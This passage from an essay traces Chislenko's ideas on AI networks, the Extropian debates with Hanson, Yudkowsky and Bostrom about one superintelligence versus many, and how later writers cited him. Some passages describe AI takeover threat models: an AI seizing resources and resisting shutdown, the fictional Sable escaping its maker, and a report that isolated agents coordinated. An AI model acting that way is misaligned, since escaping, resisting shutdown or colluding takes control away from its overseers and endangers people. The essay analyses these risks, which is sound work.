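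But whole categories of life survive much more easily than the species within them. In a May 2000 list discussion of Moravec, Hanson pointed out that very few of the species alive 400 million years ago are still around. Chislenko also picked pairs that suited his argument. Animals eat plants, or eat something that does, so they could never have survived without them. The car replaced the horse, not the pedestrian, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Human history is also poor evidence for peaceful succession, since the Neanderthals are gone and many of the largest animals of Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived.

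Chislenko's remark about peers explains the pattern better than his main claim does. Creatures compete hardest with others that need the same things, which is why elephants pose little threat to bacteria. By this rule of his, AI systems are peers of humans, because companies build them to do work that people now do, and they need land and energy that people also use.

Chislenko also took comfort in symbiosis, but that has a drawback too. Rainey (2023) suggests that humans and AI might evolve together until they merge into a new kind of individual, as once-independent cells did. The energy-producing parts of human cells descend from free-living bacteria, and although they have thrived since the merger, they can no longer live outside the cell.

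Evolution may be the wrong guide. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility. They accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral and reproduced without supervision. A hypereconomy in which programs hire and copy one another with nobody in charge sounds closer to the feral case.

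### The case for a single agent

Some Extropians thought there would be only one superintelligence. In May 1998 Dan Clemmensen told the list that it would probably begin as one person working with one computer, using an ordinary mouse and monitor. The pair would improve the computer's part so quickly that he saw "no reason to assume" a second superintelligence would exist before the first took over the world. He thought the change would come suddenly because only the software was missing.

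The philosopher Nick Bostrom made two remarks in Hanson's debate that later became central to the fear of AI. He suspected that there might not be many independent, competing agents after the singularity, and he wrote that a superintelligence could quite possibly have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a thing, and thought that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. His example illustrated that intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Bostrom later called a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* quotes his view that life from Earth will "more likely" than not form one eventually. A world government would count as a singleton, so the forecast covers more than a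 single machine.

In the same debate, Yudkowsky took the opposite view of goals. He warned readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He already saw that an order such as "serve humans" could go wrong if the machine came to interpret "serve" differently. His remedy was to impose no goals, because he still trusted a superintelligence to reason its way to the right ones.

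In the early 2000s he decided that this was a mistake. Reasoning better helps an agent reach whatever goals it has, but doesn't necessarily make those goals kinder. A superintelligence with no particular feelings about people would use their resources, and the atoms in their bodies, for something else. In 2008 he published a series of blog posts about his error. By then he had accepted Bostrom's point about the benches, but was much less confident than Bostrom had been that the builders would avoid a serious mistake.

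*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, gives the mature form of the argument. Engineers train a modern AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up with a goal that only resembled good behaviour during training. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the AI has more resources and nobody switches it off. A system with odd goals therefore has a reason to take control, and if it is far enough ahead of everyone else, nobody can prevent it. The book includes a story about one such system, Sable, which escapes from the company that made it.

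### What would give one system a decisive lead?

Whether a head start lets one laboratory dominate depends on how fast all of them are improving. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% more capable, which is a commercial advantage but not enough to rule the world. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Secrecy matters just as much, because if the rival can copy each improvement a month after the leader makes it, the leader in the fast case is only twice as capable.

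Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, listed the other requirements in Hanson's debate. The leader's technology would have to be practically unstoppable, even by simple measures such as hiding. Its owner would have to detect every rival project, be far enough ahead to prevent it, and be willing to do so despite desperate counterattacks. Nuclear weapons did not meet these requirements, since the United States could not stop other countries from building them. Sandberg also argued that advanced projects need specialists in many fields, so a small group would either lack some of them or have to become a large group to hire them all.

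The argument about specialists was strong in 1998, but the ease of copying software weakens it. A machine that masters chemistry can make ten thousand copies of itself within hours. The nuclear example is also less reassuring than it looks. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and one reason it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme is that its leaders were unwilling to start another war, a reluctance a machine might not share. Vinge pointed out in 1998 that the mere belief in a decisive lead is dangerous. He imagined two countries with military AI programmes, both convinced that the first to succeed would win for ever, taking greater and greater risks in the final hours.

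Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might let one project improve itself faster than the rest of the world could follow. It would have no need to sell its discoveries, and rivals with different designs might be unable to use them. Hanson pointed to farming and industry, which each sped up growth enormously. The people who began them gained a great deal, but neighbours copied them and no single group ended up with everything. He thought ability came from a huge stock of small improvements scattered over the whole economy, which a small project would have to outdo by itself.

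Chislenko's view puts him on Hanson's side. If intelligence depends on thousands of specialised tools that anyone can hire, newcomers can use the same tools as the leader, whose advantage is then small. This is a good reason to doubt that one agent would gain a decisive lead, but it holds only while the best tools are for hire, and a leader could buy tools from others without selling its own.

### Many agents, and people among them

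A world with no single ruler could still be a bad one for humans. Chislenko expected the goals of advanced beings to drift, and people to become specialised tools and later lose that role too. He gave no reason why the beings in such a network would keep caring about humans. Markets supply those who can pay. Goertzel recalls him saying, only half joking, that air should have a price and that those who couldn't afford it should suffocate. This was a version of a standard libertarian argument about pollution, but people with nothing left to sell in a hypereconomy would be in the same position as those who couldn't afford air.

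In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this danger could arise without a rogue machine or a sudden break. They argue that companies, governments and cultures have mostly served people, partly because these institutions could not run without them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, a government funded by taxes on automated firms has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Each change makes the others easier, because wealthy firms influence laws and media. Anyone who holds back loses ground to competitors. This argument directly challenges Moravec's pension scheme, which depends on people keeping political power through their votes after they are no longer needed.

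Nenad Tomašev of Google DeepMind and colleagues have returned to markets of AI agents, with more attention to the rules. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), they ask whether such a market is designed or grows unplanned, and how easily its troubles can spread into the human economy. They expect that, by default, it will grow unplanned, with few barriers between the two economies, so a crash among the agents would hurt people too. Among other things, they propose giving every user's agent the same starting budget in an auction for scarce resources. That would partly address the problem of people who can't pay, but the budgets could become unequal after the first round of trading.

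*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), also by Tomašev and colleagues, closely resembles Chislenko's 1997 post. It suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to each other, none of which could do everything alone. Safety tests that examine one model at a time could miss intelligence of this kind. The paper proposes a partly sealed market with audits, reputation records and human oversight. Someone would need the authority to expel agents from that market, a form of coercion Chislenko hoped to avoid.

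Such a market also depends on the agents staying where their designers put them and acting separately. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated and acted together. If agents can do that, the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of independent powers, and a market of thousands could behave like the single agent it was meant to prevent.

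## Who has read and cited Chislenko since 2000?

In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues described something close to Chislenko's network of specialised programs, but people often arrive at the same idea independently. Reprints, quotations and replies are better evidence that somebody has read him, and many of these come from people who knew him or belonged to his movement.

### The anthology

His most prominent reprint is in *The Transhumanist Reader*, which More and Vita-More edited for the academic publisher Wiley-Blackwell. One of its 42 chapters is his essay on information filters and Enhanced Reality, his name for editing what a person perceives. Another collects comments from eight of the thirteen commentators in Hanson's 1998 debate on the singularity. It includes Chislenko's case for gradual change but omits Yudkowsky's case for a sudden leap.

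The editors describe Chislenko as an AI theorist and former MIT researcher. They write that his essay "helps us think through the possibilities and implications" of a technology that had begun to appear in smartphones and on car windshields. The praise is fair, but they make him look more original than he was. They say he was writing "just a couple of years after" the World Wide Web arrived in 1990, though the essay dates from 1996. They also say Enhanced Reality is "now called 'augmented reality'", which implies that the second term replaced the first. But engineers at Boeing were already using "augmented reality" in 1992, and Chislenko himself mentions "Enhanced, Augmented, or Annotated Reality" as versions of one idea.

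The essay appears in the part of the book about enhancing human cognition, and the editors introduce it as a guide to expanding people's abilities and personalising their view of the world. They don't mention that the same essay expects humans to lose their part in evolution. The editors come closer to his view of superintelligence in their introduction to the singularity chapters, where they allow that progress might come "in fits and starts" and "without any singular event", but they name nobody who held this view. More had doubted in 1998 that there would be a sudden break, so he didn't need to get the idea from Chislenko.

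The anthology also lists Chislenko among the 23 people who wrote the original Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. Bostrom, Sandberg and More are also listed, as is Darren Reynolds, who had reported on Chislenko's talk the year before. The 2012 version calls for research into the risks of new technology and supports the well-being of all sentient beings, including any future "artificial intellects". But various people and organisations revised the text over the years and left little record of who changed what, so it is impossible to tell whether Chislenko wrote any of the sentences in it.

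This evidence shows that More valued Chislenko's work, as did his choice of Chislenko as editor of the magazine. It doesn't show whether the other contributors used his ideas. The index of More and Vita-More lists Chislenko on three pages, which contain the list of the Declaration's authors, the editors' introduction and his own comment on the singularity. None of these pages is in a chapter by anybody else. However, the index may miss passing references, as it omits even the pages of his own essay.

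### Two readers in 2000

On 9 May 2000 Yudkowsky posted a short tribute to Chislenko on the Extropians' list. The two had never met in person, but Yudkowsky had read some of the essays and predicted that they would "continue to touch minds, while humanity survives". He didn't mention a specific essay or idea, so we can't tell from the tribute what he had learned from the essays. He also wrote that Chislenko "would have seen the Singularity". Chislenko might have disagreed, since he didn't expect the Singularity to be a single event that anyone could see.

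In September of that year Goertzel published a longer assessment, in which he both praises Chislenko and disagrees with him. Goertzel explains why Chislenko, who looked forward to merging with machines, spent his working life on recommendations for shoppers. Chislenko saw ratings and reviews as a way for people to pass on what they had learned and so make one another more effective. Goertzel calls the result "a kind of collective smart drug". Websites had begun to pay people for reviews, paying more for those that other users rated highly. Chislenko hoped that science would work the same way, with scientists earning money for a paper according to how much other scientists appreciated it.

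This plan has a flaw that Goertzel doesn't discuss. Paying writers according to their readers' approval gives them a reason to write what those readers already like. A paper that shows a whole field is mistaken might earn almost nothing for years, because the people it criticises would be rating it. Chislenko's system would need some way to pay the author later, once the field had accepted the paper's argument.

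Goertzel objects to Chislenko's politics. He notes that Chislenko treated money as the measure of value, yet gave his essays away and helped younger thinkers without asking for anything in return. Goertzel compares him to Nietzsche, who preached hardness but was gentle with everyone around him. Goertzel thinks both men lived by better principles than the ones they wrote down, and he worries about readers who would know only the writings.

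He had tried to raise this with the Extropians in the mid-1990s, when he joined their e-mail list for a free 30-day trial. He suggested that compassion, by which he meant acting for the good of others without requiring anything in return, was an ethical universal, and that complex societies could not have evolved without it. Members replied with some abuse and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, then returned to their earlier topics. When the trial ended, he decided not to pay the annual fee, though he conceded that charging one was consistent with their philosophy.

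Goertzel thought the claim that unregulated technology would eventually make the poor better off was plausible but wrong. He was more bothered by how little the Extropians wrote about the question. He imagined a far future in which "cyborg despots" sell air at fifty dollars per cubic metre and quote Extropian writings to argue that humans were going to become obsolete anyway.

The objection counts more against Chislenko's politics than against his theory. The programs in a hypereconomy could exchange their estimates just as well in a country that gives every citizen an income and free air. Chislenko believed in both the hypereconomy and the abolition of government, so Goertzel had good reason to discuss them together, but a reader can accept the hypereconomy without accepting the abolition of government.

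Goertzel concluded that people should read the Extropians because they had thought about parts of the future more thoroughly than almost anyone. He also wrote that their alliance of technology with uncompassionate libertarianism "must be opposed with great vigor". He was comforted that they were marginal, and thought they were very unlikely ever to gain the power to impose their ideas. He was right about the politics, since no country has abolished its government, but he underestimated how far their arguments about AI would spread. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had both argued with Chislenko's friends on the Extropians' list, became two of the most influential writers on the dangers of superintelligence.

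### Infomorph and fyborg

Charles Platt introduced the word "infomorph" in his 1991 novel *The Silicon Man*, where a character defines it as "intelligence held in a computer memory". Platt's infomorph is one human mind that has moved into a computer. Chislenko adopted the word in his 1996 essay "Networking in the Mind Age" but changed its meaning. His infomorphs need not have begun as people, and each is spread over many places at once.

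The change matters because many institutions depend on counting people. The Daily Omnivore's *Infomorph*, a 2012 blog entry on the word's history, describes the problems that Chislenko raised. Democracy is "decision-making by body count", and it is unclear how that could work if nobody can say where one person stops and the next begins. A court might want a warrant to search an infomorph's memory, which the infomorph might have encrypted. Infomorphs might take out medical insurance against structural damage, or just back themselves up regularly. Platt's infomorphs would be less of a problem for elections, because each is still one person and could have one vote.

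Later writers mostly kept to Platt's meaning. In the 2002 role-playing game *Transhuman Space*, an infomorph is any sentient or nearly sentient program, whether it is a copy of a human mind or an AI built from scratch. In the online game *EVE Online*, "Infomorph Psychology" is a skill for pilots who move their minds from one cloned body to another. Both games have single minds that change carriers, which are easier to play than a being with no fixed membership.

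According to the blog The Daily Omnivore, Amber Case, who studies how people live with technology, considers people "partial infomorphs" if they use social networks or leave writing behind when they die. She starts from a human being, as Platt did, but spreads that person over a network, as Chislenko did. The blog discusses her after Chislenko but doesn't say that she got the idea from him.

In an essay that was online by January 2017, the Russian-American futurist Alex Vikoulov credits Platt with the word and Chislenko with making it popular, then quotes three long passages from Chislenko and builds on them. In one passage, Chislenko points out that an accident or an attack can destroy a body more easily than something spread over many places. He says that complex things with no natural limit to their lives, such as ant colonies, large ecologies and cultures, are all distributed, whereas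 organisms contain mechanisms for their own destruction. He concludes that only distributed systems can hope for true immortality, and that they are "the only ones to deserve it, too".

The examples are weaker than they look. Many ant colonies have a single queen and die out soon after she does, and plenty of cultures have vanished. Being spread out also gives no protection against a fault that all the parts share. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. Programs that are easy to copy, as Chislenko expected them to be, would be especially likely to share faults.

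Vikoulov also repeats Chislenko's views that location will stop earning rent and that moving knowledge between fields will matter as much as moving goods once did. But he expects the network to remove the barriers that protect property, privacy and security, because they make it less efficient, and to become a single "Infomorph Commonality". Money would lose its guiding role, and the parts would cooperate like the parts of a brain. If it extended far enough, it would become one intelligence filling the universe, which he compares to God. This is close to the "super-Borg" that Chislenko feared. Vikoulov keeps Chislenko's network but leaves out the market and the safeguards that were supposed to stop it from becoming one.

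The index of More and Vita-More has a long entry for "cyborg" but none for "infomorph" or "fyborg", Chislenko's word for a person extended by outside technology. The idea behind "fyborg" still appears in the book under other names.

### Ideas that others had first

In a chapter of More and Vita-More that first appeared in 2007, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that people absorb the good tools they use, so that somebody tapping the ground with a stick feels the ground and not the stick. Clark has experiments to support this, which Chislenko lacked. In the 1960s and 1970s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues fitted blind people with a grid of blunt nails that pressed on their backs in patterns from a camera on their heads. At first they felt only a tingling. After walking and eating with the device for a while, they began to report rough, almost visual impressions of approaching objects,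 and they ducked when somebody threw a ball at their heads. With systems of this kind, people could hit a ball rolling off a table more than 95% of the time.

These experiments bear on Chislenko's proposal to wire outside sensors into the nervous system, so that people would come to feel their technology as part of their bodies. A company's poor results could then give its owner "a real pain in the neck". Clark reports that the grid seemed to work only when the wearers controlled the camera, because their brains had to learn how the signal changed as they moved. An owner has no similar control over the signal from a company's results, and so would probably feel the pain without coming to feel the company as part of their body.

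Bach-y-Rita started this work when Chislenko was a child, so the idea can't have come from Chislenko. Several other ideas that resemble his also appeared too early to have come from him. Researchers at Xerox described a collaborative filtering system in 1992. In 1993, four years before Chislenko's talk about fyborgs, Gregory Stock published *Metaman*, a book about humans and machines merging into a global superorganism.

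Chislenko's influence on later recommendation systems is harder to judge. His designs could have reached other companies through the engineers he worked with at Firefly, or through Microsoft after it bought the firm. Goertzel doesn't trace the designs past the sale. Amazon was already recommending films to Goertzel in 2000, but its engineers could have learned the method from many other people.

The idea of a market of programs also has an earlier source, the Agoric Papers, which Mark Miller and Eric Drexler published in 1988. They describe programs that buy and sell computer memory and processing time. Someone designing a market for AI agents today could have started from these papers rather than from Chislenko. His distinctive addition was the second signal beside the price, and an engineer who used his formula for it would be much more likely to have read him than one who only let programs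 trade.
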